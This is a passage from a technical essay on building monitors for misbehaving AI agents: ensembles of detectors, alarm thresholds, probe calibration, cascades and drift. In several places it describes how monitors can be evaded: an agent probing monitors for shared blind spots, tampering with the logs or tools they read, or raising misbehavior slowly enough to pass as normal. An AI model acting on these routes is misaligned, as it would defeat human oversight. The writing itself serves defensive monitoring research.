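| Choosing the better response (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every task, although a developer would need labeled cases to know which judge that was. On MNLI, the mean correlation between judges was 0.39, so no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous votes were wrong 9% of the time.

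Some of this might come from questions with debatable answers, because the correct label was whichever one most of 100 human annotators chose. But on items where at least 80% agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67. Changing the prompt or the sampling temperature made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94.

Such correlations reduce how much a monitoring system gains from combining detectors. Suppose it has nine, each with an AUROC of 0.85 and scores that follow bell curves. At a false positive rate of 1%, one detector catches about 20% of misbehavior, and the average of all nine would catch 98% if their errors were independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average catches only 44%, and adding more detectors with the same correlation could not raise that above 51%. The correlated nine still catch more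 than twice as much as one detector, so a correlated set can be worth running.

### Where independence comes from

Using different companies' models helps only a little. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern among more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies and architectures. This is indirect evidence about monitors. A monitor that only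 decides whether to flag a case can be wrong about it in just one way, so two monitors that are both wrong always give the same wrong answer. The relevant figure for such monitors is how often both are wrong about the same case.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often models err together when choosing the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each over 90% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

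Pairs of one leading and one small model had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three leading models from different companies were more accurate than either group, at 93.3%, despite their low effective number. More independent evidence doesn't compensate for weak models if every vote counts equally.

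A developer can sometimes improve both accuracy and variety by replacing redundant members of a set of detectors. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) looked for panels of five or seven judges that would do better than a panel of the most accurate ones. Swapping at most two members raised one measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd.

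The same paper found that all 32 judges were equivalent to about two independent judges when measured by their yes-or-no errors on the inference tasks, but to 4.2 to 6.5 when measured by how many different directions their errors took relative to the spread of human answers. For a monitor, the relevant errors are missed misbehavior and false alarms. A developer should calculate the correlation between detectors separately for each, since detectors might share one kind of error and not the other.

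### What pairwise correlations leave out

The effective number describes how well an average performs, but not the share of misbehavior that every detector misses. The table below compares two sets of three detectors on four equally common kinds of misbehavior.

| Kind of misbehavior | Detectors in set 1 that miss it | Detectors in set 2 that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 and 3 | None |
| B | 1 | 1 and 2 |
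| C | 2 | 1 and 3 |
| D | 3 | 2 and 3 |

In both sets, each detector misses half of all misbehavior and each pair misses a quarter, as if the two were independent. The correlation between detectors is therefore zero, and the effective number of detectors is three. But set 1 as a whole misses a quarter of all misbehavior, while set 2 misses none.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all members of a group fail together. Chen also tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate that standard statistical models predicted from the pairwise correlations. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A developer should therefore test detectors on many kinds of misbehavior and count directly how often all of them miss the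 same case.

Disagreement among detectors can't replace this count. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part that all judges share and a part of its own. If the shared part has variance *S* and the individual parts have variance *U*, the average of *k* judges has an error variance of

*S* + *U*/*k*

The judges' scores vary around their average by (*k* − 1)*U*/*k*, where *k* is the number of judges and *U* is the variance of each judge's independent error. This disagreement doesn't depend on *S*, the variance of the error they share. With ten judges and *S* and *U* both equal to 1, the disagreement is 0.9 and the error variance of the average score is 1.1. If *S* rises to 5, the error variance rises to 5.1 but the disagreement stays at 0.9. Judges that all overrate a response by the same amount produce the same scores as accurate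 judges of a better response, so detecting a shared error requires an outside check, such as misbehavior that the developer planted.

Shared error matters more when outputs are selected by their scores. Afrin and Shihab consider a system that generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest average score from a set of judges. The more responses it generates, the more likely it is that the winner scored well because of the judges' shared error. An agent that could test several plans against a set of monitors and use the one they rated least suspicious would exploit their shared blind spots in the same way.

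### Rules for combining alarms

The developer also has to decide how to combine the detectors' outputs into an alarm. The simplest rule raises an alarm if any detector fires. A quorum rule requires at least *q* detectors to fire, and an averaging rule compares the detectors' mean score with a threshold.

Suppose five detectors make independent errors, and each has a detection rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 1%. If any one of them can raise an alarm, the set catches 97% of misbehavior but flags 4.9% of benign tasks. Requiring at least two to fire catches 81% and flags 0.1%, and requiring at least three catches 50% and flags 0.001%.

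Adjusting the detectors' thresholds so that every rule flags 1% of benign tasks makes the comparison fairer. The table assumes scores follow bell curves and separates misbehavior that affects all five detectors from misbehavior that only one can detect.

| Rule | Caught if all five respond | Caught if only one responds |
|---|---|---|
| Any detector fires | 82% | 30% |
| At least two fire | 96% | 9% |
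| At least three fire | 98% | 5% |
| Average score | 99.8% | 10% |

Averaging is best when every detector picks up some evidence, because it combines weak signals that no single detector would flag. But if only one detector responds, the other four dilute its score, and the any-fires rule is three times as good. Unfamiliar misbehavior may well trigger only one detector, so the rule that performs best on known examples could be a poor choice for new ones.

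Evidence from computer security fits this. *TAD* (2022) combined detectors for attacks designed to evade network intrusion systems. It predicted that majority voting would be the least effective rule, because some attacks alter only a few features, which most detectors don't examine. Two other rules did give better results overall. *Diversity for Security*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, reported that detection improved significantly when either of two antivirus products could raise the alarm. The study tested 32 products on 1,599 malware samples but no harmless files, so it couldn't measure the additional false alarms.

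Mixed ensembles of AI control monitors can beat a single monitor in direct tests. But Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, found that an ensemble's gain over its best member shrank as the members improved.

The rule also determines which correlations do harm. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example of two events that each have a 5% chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 9.75% and the chance of both is 0.25%. With the correlation in the example, the chance of at least one falls to 8.3%, but the chance of both rises to 1.7%.

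When two detectors' false alarms are positively correlated, they produce fewer false alarms in total under the any-fires rule, but more if both detectors have to fire. Positively correlated misses hurt under the any-fires rule, because misbehavior escapes only when both detectors miss it. The any-fires rule therefore works best with detectors that have different misses but the same false alarms. A quorum needs detectors that respond to the same misbehavior but have different false alarms.

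### Screening a thousand random detectors

In negative selection, any detector that survives screening can usually raise an alarm. Whether the screening prevents false alarms depends on why the detectors fire.

Suppose a developer generates 1,000 candidates, and each fires on a fresh benign task with probability 0.001, independently of the other candidates and of what it did before. The developer runs them on 1,000 benign tasks and discards every candidate that fires. The chance that a candidate passes is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 36.8%, so about 368 remain. Each has a perfect record. But on a new benign task, the chance that at least one fires is

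1 − 0.999³⁶⁸ = 31%

Without screening, the false alarm rate would have been 63%. Screening lowered it only by reducing the number of detectors, so discarding 632 at random would have worked equally well. The remaining detectors passed by chance and are no less likely than the discarded ones to fire on the next task. Screening on more tasks would reduce false alarms further, but only by removing almost all the detectors, and the misbehavior they could have caught would then be missed.

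Now suppose that 100 of the candidates fire on 1% of benign tasks and the other 900 never do. The average rate is still 0.001, and without screening the set would again flag 63% of new tasks. But a candidate from the first group has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 tasks, so screening removes virtually all of that group and leaves the 900 that raise no false alarms.

Screening out detectors that fire on benign tasks helps only if detectors differ in lasting ways, so that those that fired before are more likely to fire again. This is true in the thymus, where a receptor that binds a self peptide will bind it again. It may not be true of a detector that fires because of random variation in how an agent words its reasoning. Developers can check by screening detectors on one batch of benign tasks, then running both the survivors and the rejects on a second batch. If both groups fire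 equally often on the second batch, screening has not reduced false alarms.

Even if detectors have lasting differences in their false alarm rates, screening may not be enough for a large set. Suppose 900 candidates fire on 0.01% of benign tasks and the other 100 fire on 0.91%, so the average is again 0.1%. Screening on 1,000 benign tasks removes the worse group and leaves about 814 of the better one. Together, those 814 still flag about 8% of new benign tasks, because most detectors with such a low rate raise no false alarms in 1,000 tasks.

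### What a quorum repairs and what it loses

A quorum can deal with stray false alarms that screening can't. The table again uses the 368 surviving detectors with independent false alarms. The third column assumes each detector has an independent 1% chance of responding to the new misbehavior. The fourth column is for misbehavior that exactly two detectors recognize, so a quorum larger than two can catch it only if other detectors fire by chance. The last column uses the detection rates in the third and assumes that one task in 10,000 involves misbehavior.

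| Detectors that must fire | Benign tasks flagged | Caught if each detector has a 1% chance | Caught if two detectors recognize it | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 98% | 100% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 88% | 100% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.63% | 71% | 31% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.056% | 50% | 5.3% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.004% | 31% | 0.6% | 43% |

Requiring five detectors to fire instead of one makes false alarms more than 7,000 times rarer, but reduces detection of misbehavior that many detectors might recognize by about two thirds. This is a good trade when misbehavior is rare. However, the quorum of five misses nearly all misbehavior that only two detectors recognize. Random generation was meant to provide detectors for such cases, so a developer might review these cases separately, for example by having a second monitor read a small sample of the tasks that set off only one or two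 detectors.

The false positive rates in the table assume that the detectors fire independently. Suppose instead that 1% of benign tasks are unusual, and that each detector has a 10% chance of firing on those and never fires on the rest. Each detector still has a false positive rate of 0.001, but an unusual task sets off about 37 detectors on average, so the set flags nearly all unusual tasks and none of the others. Under the any-fires rule, the false positive rate falls from 31% to 1%. With a quorum of five, it rises from 0.004% to 1%, about 250 times as many false alarms.

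The correlation between two detectors' false alarms in this example is only 0.1, but that makes 368 detectors equivalent to about 10 independent ones by the formula above. The immune quorum has the same problem with self peptides that many T cells happen to recognize.

Shared causes can also make a quorum miss misbehavior. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated groups of three AI reviewers, where a group failed on an unsafe task if at least two reviewers were wrong. Normally, the groups failed on 0.2% to 1.3% of these tasks. When the reviewers were affected by a common fault, such as a faulty tool or a misleading observation, the groups failed on 82% to 99.6%. An agent that can alter the logs or tool outputs that all its monitors read could cause such a fault deliberately.

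## Setting alarm thresholds on benign work

The calculations for combined detectors assumed that each detector's false positive rate was known. In practice, a developer has to measure that rate by running the detector on benign work, then choose a threshold that keeps false alarms rare enough. This calibration limits a monitor's reactions to benign work, roughly as tolerance limits the immune system's reactions to the body's own tissue. The thymus kills many of the T cells that react to the body's own molecules, whereas a developer can keep a reactive detector and raise its threshold, though this also makes it less sensitive to misbehavior.

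### Collecting benign cases

The benign sample has to include work that resembles misbehavior, because such work causes most false alarms. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes activation probes that Google DeepMind built to detect users asking its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. The benign examples included ordinary traffic and "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a question about how hackers exploited a known flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach or a request to check code for vulnerabilities. Cybersecurity experts selected and labeled the short hard negatives.

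A sample that omits one kind of benign work can make a monitor look far better than it is. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a system that watches conversations among AI agents. One component looked for suspicious patterns, such as bursts of messages or repeated questions, without reading the content. It caught 40 of 50 adversarial conversations. It also flagged all 25 benign conversations in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question, and none of the other 25 benign ones. If the test had left out the benign conversations with repeated questions, the measured false positive rate would have been zero instead of 50%.

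The developer also has to decide how much each kind of error matters. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds, they gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, the share of attacks missed a weight of 5 and the false positive rate on hard negatives a weight of 2. They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many. For their preferred type of probe, this change reduced the share of short attacks missed from 17% to 9%, but increased the share of ordinary short prompts flagged from 0.2% to 0.7%.

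### What counts as one false alarm

A monitor that scores every step of a task has many chances to raise a false alarm on it. If each check has a false positive rate of *p* and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) uses this formula to show that a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes 22.6% over five checks, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. These figures assume that the checks are independent, which checks on the same task rarely are. If the checks always fire together, the rate per task stays at *p*, and if no two ever do, it is *n* times *p* (up to 100%). The rate per task therefore can't be calculated from the rate per check alone, however many individual steps are tested.

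Long tasks require a very low false alarm rate at each step. If an agent takes 200 steps and the checks are independent, keeping false alarms to 1% of tasks requires a rate of about 0.005% per step.

Calibrating on whole tasks is simpler. The developer records each benign task's highest score across all steps and sets the threshold from these maximums, which already reflect the number of checks and any correlation between them. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses this rule to predict robot failures.

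Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, applied the same idea to text that a language model is still writing. They used the same threshold at every step and counted a false alarm if a safe output's score crossed it at any point. The single threshold kept false alarms within the chosen limits on mathematics problems and on conversations with people trying to provoke harmful answers. A more complicated method, which models the scores separately at each step, caught more of the incorrect solutions but raised its alarms later. One version also exceeded false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% in a test with a weaker model.

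Controlling false alarms does not guarantee detection. Schirmer and colleagues caught nearly all harmful outputs in one data set, where the underlying classifier had been trained for that exact task, but under 80% in another, where it was a general safety classifier.

### How many benign cases a threshold needs

The most cautious usable threshold is the highest score in the benign sample. Suppose the developer wants a false positive rate of at most *α*. The threshold breaks this limit only if none of the *m* sampled cases comes from the highest-scoring fraction *α* of all benign work. That happens with probability (1 − *α*)ᵐ, so keeping the risk below *δ* requires

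*m* ≥ ln *δ* / ln(1 − *α*)

At 95% confidence, Gao gets 59 cases for a 5% limit, and the same formula gives 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. The number of cases needed at this confidence level is roughly 3 divided by the limit.

The method that Schirmer and colleagues call conformal risk control needs fewer cases, at least 1/*α* − 1, because its guarantee is weaker. It keeps the false positive rate within the limit only on average over all the samples a developer might have drawn.

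| Limit on false positives | Cases for 95% confidence | Cases for the limit to hold on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 9,999 |

The difference matters to a developer who has only one sample. With 19 cases and the threshold set at the highest score, the actual false positive rate has a 38% chance of exceeding 5%.

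Even the larger numbers are minimums. With exactly 59 cases, one odd benign task can set the threshold so high that the monitor catches very little. A larger sample allows a lower threshold for the same false-alarm limit. In Gao's tests, a 5% limit required setting the threshold at the highest benign score with 69 cases, but at the twelfth highest with 372.

The cases also have to be independent. One of Gao's tests used a benchmark of web tasks in which many runs came from the same template. The test runs alone contained 2,237 scored steps, but Gao had only 23 independent benign templates for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% limit. Gao therefore set no threshold, although the probe had an AUROC of 0.87. Gao warns against reporting zero false alarms as a success when a monitor has no threshold and so cannot raise any.

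Finally, the tasks used to set the threshold have to be benign. If agents cheat on 0.8% of tasks, the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tests, then 2,995 unchecked tasks would include about 24 cases of cheating. A good monitor would give those the highest scores, and a threshold set above them would miss similar cheating later. Checking all 2,995 tasks at ten minutes each would take about 500 hours.

### Each monitor needs its own threshold

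Two monitors can recognize the same misbehavior but score it on different scales. Gosmar and Dahl had two small language models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 8B, score messages for risk, at first with the same thresholds for both. Qwen3 caught only 40% of attacks in the half of the data held back for testing, mostly because its scores were on a different scale. After they adjusted its threshold using the other half, it caught 69%, and its false positive rate rose from 1.6% to 4.1%. This adjustment used labeled attacks as well as benign messages, so it might not carry over to new kinds of attack.

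A text monitor that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, but changing the wording of its instructions has a similar effect. Yang and colleagues found that requiring Gemini 2.5 Flash to quote evidence cut the share of misbehavior it missed from 15% to 7%, but raised its false alarm rate from 36% to 58%. Showing it a few labeled examples instead gave a miss rate of 11% and a false alarm rate of 46%. Across their 22 monitors, those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two rates was −0.54).

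Qwen3-14B was an exception to this trade-off, since asking for evidence reduced both its miss rate, from 30% to 20%, and its false alarm rate, from 39% to 36%. But all these false alarm rates are hundreds of times too high for rare misbehavior. Rewording a prompt is a crude way to reduce them, and a monitor that outputs a score gives the developer much finer control.

### High AUROC, few detections

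Gao audited activation monitors as a developer would use them, fixing every threshold before looking at the test results. In three separate tests, the monitors had to recognize high-stakes requests, predict whether a model would refuse a request, and predict whether an agent would carry out an attacker's instructions after reading them in a tool's output. The table shows the results for monitors that combined activations with information from the text.

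| Test | AUROC | 5% limit: caught, false alarms | 10% limit: caught, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.96 | 64%, 0.7% | 74%, 2.3% |
| Refusals | 0.93 | 72%, 2.4% | 78%, 9.1% |
| Injected instructions | 0.80 | 3%, 0% | 58%, 20% |

Activations clearly helped in the first two tests. At the 5% limit, a monitor without them caught 38% of high-stakes requests and 61% of refusals. Still, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 missed a third of the cases, which is worse than readers might expect from that score.

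The third test went much worse. A secondary monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but at its 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack. At its 10% setting it caught four. With so few cases, its true detection rate at the 5% setting could be as high as 9%, which would still be poor.

Part of the explanation is that each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, as if the system might retry it ten times, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the monitor. Gao repeated the analysis with only the first attempt. At the 10% limit, the combined monitor's false positive rate fell from 20% to 12%, and detection rose from 58% to 64%. This version had only 34 benign cases and 14 bad ones, so the differences are uncertain, but they show why a developer has to decide before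 calibrating whether a case is one attempt or several.

Training a probe specifically for low false positive rates can help, but not dependably. Gao retrained the refusal probe to rank cases well at false positive rates below 10%, ignoring higher rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A version trained for a 5% limit caught 57% of refusals, compared with 72% for the original.

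### Testing on new kinds of work

A certified threshold is valid only if future benign work resembles the calibration sample. In Gao's test with injected instructions, the two main monitors that used activations had thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10%, but the actual rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. Chance alone would produce a rate as high as 18.7% only about once in 570 tests. A monitor that used no activations also reached 20%, so the problem was not limited to activation probes. The calibration and test tasks came from the same benchmark, and a developer's real workload would probably differ more from its calibration sample than these test tasks did.

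The overall false-alarm rate can also be low when the rate on one kind of work is high. At the 5% limit, the monitor without activations flagged 2.7% of benign cases overall but 14% (2 of 14) of those involving the messaging application Slack, though the Slack figure is rough because the sample is so small. A developer could set a separate threshold for each kind of work, but each threshold would need its own sample of benign tasks. For 20 kinds of work and a limit of 0.1%, the samples would total almost 60,000 tasks.

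The Gemini probes did worst on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained most of them on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens and were mostly harmless code. The table compares some of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to look for misuse.

| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Hard negatives flagged | Benign long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
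|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 11% | 0.5% | 14% | 99% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 88% |
| Probe using each component's highest token score | 1.1% | 6% | 82% | 10% | 0% |
| Preferred probe | 0.7% | 7% | 1.2% | 9% | 3% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 7% | 1.2% | 9% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14% | 0.7% | 9% | 6% |

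Averaging a probe's token scores over a long prompt hides a short attack. Using the highest score avoids this, but it checks a long harmless prompt against the threshold hundreds of thousands of times, so even a single monitor has many chances to raise a false alarm. One such probe flagged 82% of these prompts. The preferred probe computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest of those averages, so one stray token has less influence and a short attack still stands out.

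An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most. Training it on long prompts worked about as well as the preferred design but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. Calibrating on long benign prompts would have revealed the 82% false positive rate, but to find the missed attacks, a developer also needs long tasks with planted misbehavior.

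Monitors also vary because a probe starts from random weights, so a different random seed can give a noticeably different monitor even with the same design and data. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the one that did best on a separate validation set. For one design, the weighted test error was 7.6% for the median seed, 4.5% for the chosen seed and 2.2% for the best seed. The validation set was useful for choosing a seed, but far from perfect at finding the best one.

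Choosing the seed this way typically reduced the error by only 0.3 percentage points, whereas the gap between the best design and the averaged linear probe was 3.9 points. Even so, a threshold calibrated for one seed may be wrong for another, so a developer should calibrate the threshold for the exact probe that will run and recalibrate after retraining it.

### Passing uncertain cases to a second monitor

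A developer can set two thresholds instead of one. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe clears any prompt that scores below the lower threshold and flags any that scores above the upper one. A larger language model decides the rest. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, so the total cost depends almost entirely on how many prompts fall between the thresholds.

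A cascade of the preferred probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. This was possible because the probe was sometimes right when Flash was wrong. The margin of error is wide, so the saving in cost is better established than the gain in accuracy. The paper puts the share of cases passed to Flash at 8% in the main text but about 3% in an appendix.

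How many false alarms a second monitor removes depends on which benign cases reach it. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000,000 tasks are bad, and the first monitor raises 80 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. If Flash reviews all these alarms and misses 8.6% of the bad tasks, its miss rate on short attacks, 73 true alarms remain. If it also wrongly confirms 0.3% of the false alarms, its rate on ordinary prompts, 30 false alarms remain and 71% of the final alarms are real. But benign tasks that set off the first monitor are more likely to resemble hard negatives, of which Flash flags 14%. At that rate, about 1,400 false alarms remain and only 5% of the final alarms are real.

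The cascade resembles costimulation, in which a T cell needs a second signal before it attacks. In both, a sensitive first test that uses few resources needs confirmation. But a T cell's second signal comes from the condition of the surrounding tissue, while the second monitor reads the same prompt as the probe. A prompt that disguises an attack well enough may get past both. When Kramár and colleagues had a model rewrite attacks as stories, the preferred probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Independent evidence of harm would be closer to the T cell's second signal.

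A very high probe score triggers an alarm without confirmation, whereas a T cell normally needs both signals, however well its receptor binds. A T cell that gets only the first signal also becomes less responsive, while a rejected alarm leaves the probe unchanged. A developer could imitate this loss of responsiveness by adding rejected alarms to the hard negatives for the next round of training, if someone has checked that they were false.

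The order in which monitors act also determines whether they share one another's false alarms. Gosmar and Dahl combined their language models with four simple rules that flag suspicious phrases, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. They tested the combinations on 500 attacks and 500 benign messages, some of which quoted such phrases.

| Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign messages flagged |
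|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 130 | 50 |
| Gemma 4 alone | 419 | 57 |
| Gemma 4, rules and pattern check, any can raise an alarm | 419 | 84 |
| Gemma 4 in a cascade with two precise rules | 419 | 57 |
| Qwen3 alone | 217 | 11 |
| Qwen3, rules and pattern check, any can raise an alarm | 276 | 58 |
| Qwen3 in a cascade with two precise rules | 232 | 23 |

Adding the rules to Gemma 4 produced 27 more false alarms. It produced no new detections, because Gemma 4 already caught every attack that the rules did. In the cascade, only the two most precise rules could raise an alarm themselves, and Gemma 4 decided everything else. This removed the 27 extra false alarms, and Gemma 4 no longer had to process 89 of the 1,000 messages. That saved time, because Gemma 4 took over nine seconds per message on a laptop and the rules took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

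The rules were more useful with Qwen3, which missed many easy attacks at its original threshold. Together with the pattern check, they caught 59 more attacks but raised 47 more false alarms. Recalibrating Qwen3 might have caught those attacks with fewer false alarms. The messages were synthetic, and the benign ones were written to include phrases that trigger the rules, so the rules' false positive rate on real traffic could be lower.

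### Recalibrating after the model changes

A probe trained on a model's activations may not work after developers update the model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small open models, then tested the frozen probes after twelve kinds of update. Some updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model takes fewer resources to run. The others were fine-tuning, which trains the model further.

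Quantization did little harm to the probes, lowering AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of tests, compared with 43% to 54% for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan counted as unusable. Probes that detect personal information degraded most, with large drops in 57% of tests. Those that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones resembling them had large drops in only 8%.

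The information was usually still in the activations, but in a different form, and probes retrained on the updated model recovered nearly all the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the old and new models on the same prompts, learns a transformation that approximately maps the new activations to the old ones, and applies it before the original probe. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, by the lenient standard that a probe had to regain half of its lost AUROC or rise above 0.70.

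Restoring AUROC doesn't restore the threshold, because scores can shift while their order stays the same. The developer still has to run the repaired probe on fresh benign work to reset the threshold. The repair also treats every difference between the two models as a change in how they represent things. If the update has changed how the model reasons about ordinary tasks, perhaps by teaching it to cheat, the transformation could hide this by making the new activations look normal. Testing the repaired probe on known misbehavior by the updated model would help to rule this out.

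### Slow drift

Normal work changes even when the model doesn't, because users bring new tasks and agents get new tools. A fixed threshold will then raise more and more false alarms. A monitor that recalibrates itself on recent work can reduce these, but it can also learn to treat misbehavior as normal if the misbehavior grows slowly.

Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 1%. An agent then starts copying more data than its tasks require, a little more each day, so its average score rises by 0.02 standard deviations a day. After 100 days, the average has risen by two standard deviations, and the original threshold would flag 37% of the agent's tasks. A threshold that the monitor resets each day, using that agent's previous 30 days, would flag only about 2%, because it rises along with the scores. If the average rose by the same amount overnight, both thresholds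 would flag 37% of tasks on the first day.

The monitor can't avoid this just by adapting more slowly. A harmless change in the work could raise scores by the same amount, and the original threshold would flag 37% of benign tasks. The scores alone don't show which has happened, so someone has to examine a sample of the recent tasks before the monitor adopts them as its new standard for normal work. LISYS had a similar weakness because its new detectors learned from live traffic that nobody had checked.

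A developer can limit the damage by comparing recent scores with the original baseline as well as with last month's, since many small changes add up to a large one. Rerunning a fixed set of planted misbehavior after every recalibration also helps. If the monitor catches less of it than before, the new threshold is too loose, but this test can't show whether the monitor is also missing more misbehavior unlike the planted examples.

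Frequent recalibration also weakens the statistical guarantee. A threshold certified with 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of exceeding its false-alarm limit. If a developer sets a new threshold from a fresh sample every month, the chance that at least one of the year's twelve exceeds the limit could be as high as 46%. Gao notes that the certificate does not cover repeated redeployments like these and lists calibration drift as an open problem.

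## Where the comparison with biology misleads

Good thresholds and varied detectors are of limited use if a developer has the wrong threat in mind. Misbehaving models differ from infections in several ways, and each difference can lead a developer who copies the immune system to make a design mistake.

### Misbehavior made of ordinary actions

A germ brings foreign molecules into the body, but a model's misbehavior often consists entirely of actions that are part of its normal work. An agent may have good reason to read a customer database and to send emails, but emailing the database to an outsider is a leak. In the build-cache example, deleting a file was harmful only because another team was using it.

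Developers who think in terms of infection may build detectors that check each action separately for something foreign. If every step of a leak is acceptable by itself, these detectors will miss it, no matter how many of them run. Checking sequences of actions takes far more benign data, because an agent with 50 kinds of action can perform 2,500 ordered pairs and 125,000 sequences of three. A sample that covers every single action may cover few of those sequences. Even the full sequence may not show whether the agent misbehaved, because one user may have authorized the same steps that another prohibited.

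Cancer is a closer parallel. A tumor consists of the body's own cells, which divide and recruit blood vessels as healthy cells sometimes do, but at the wrong time and place. T cells can recognize some of a tumor's mutated peptides, but most of the peptides it displays also appear on healthy cells. The immune system does provide some protection. *Spectrum of Cancer Risk Among US Solid Organ Transplant Recipients* (Engels, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2011) reports that transplant recipients, who take drugs that suppress immunity, get cancer about twice as often as other people. Part of that increase reflects worse control of infections, because viruses cause some of these cancers. About one person in five develops cancer even with a working immune system, so developers have less to copy from the body's defense against cancer.

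Infection is still a reasonable model for prompt injection, where hostile text enters from outside. Wang and colleagues' results fit this division between outside attacks and an agent's own misbehavior. Their monitor was much better at recognizing injected instructions than at recognizing an agent's misuse of its tools.

The immune system also has a useful response to threats that look like self. Some tumors and infected cells stop displaying MHC molecules, which hides them from T cells, but natural killer cells attack cells that display too few of these molecules. A monitor could similarly raise an alarm when something expected, such as a report, is absent. The original negative selection algorithm could not do this.

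### Normal work that keeps changing

Most of the body's proteins stay the same for life, so a T cell that passed its tests in childhood is still mostly safe decades later. But an agent's normal work changes with each new task, tool and model version. These changes make scores drift, and they also create a problem for anyone who treats "self" as a list that only grows.

*Agent-Native Immune System* tests proposed defenses on a collection of benign behavior that grows over the agent's history. Suppose each new detector has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reacting to any given kind of benign work, which is the best breadth when the collection has 1,000 kinds. About 37% of new detectors will pass the test. If the collection grows to 3,000 kinds, only 5% will pass, and some of the others will fail because they react to work done with tools that nobody uses any more. The developer then has to make more,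 narrower detectors or remove outdated work from the collection.

The difference is one of degree, because the body's self changes too. Sperm proteins first appear at puberty, and a pregnant woman carries a fetus with many of the father's proteins. The body tolerates these proteins partly by keeping immune cells away from certain tissues and partly through regulatory T cells. Developers have the advantage of knowing in advance when a new tool or model version will go into use. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) recommends refreshing an agent's behavioral baseline after such updates. Developers could also run the detectors on trial tasks before an update goes live.

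### A threat that can reason about the monitor

A germ's mutations are random with respect to the receptors it will meet, and the coverage formula for random receptors depends on this. If a set of detectors misses 1% of the possible kinds of misbehavior, a kind picked at random has a 1% chance of escaping. But if a model could predict which kinds would escape, it could pick one every time, and the 99% coverage would provide no protection.

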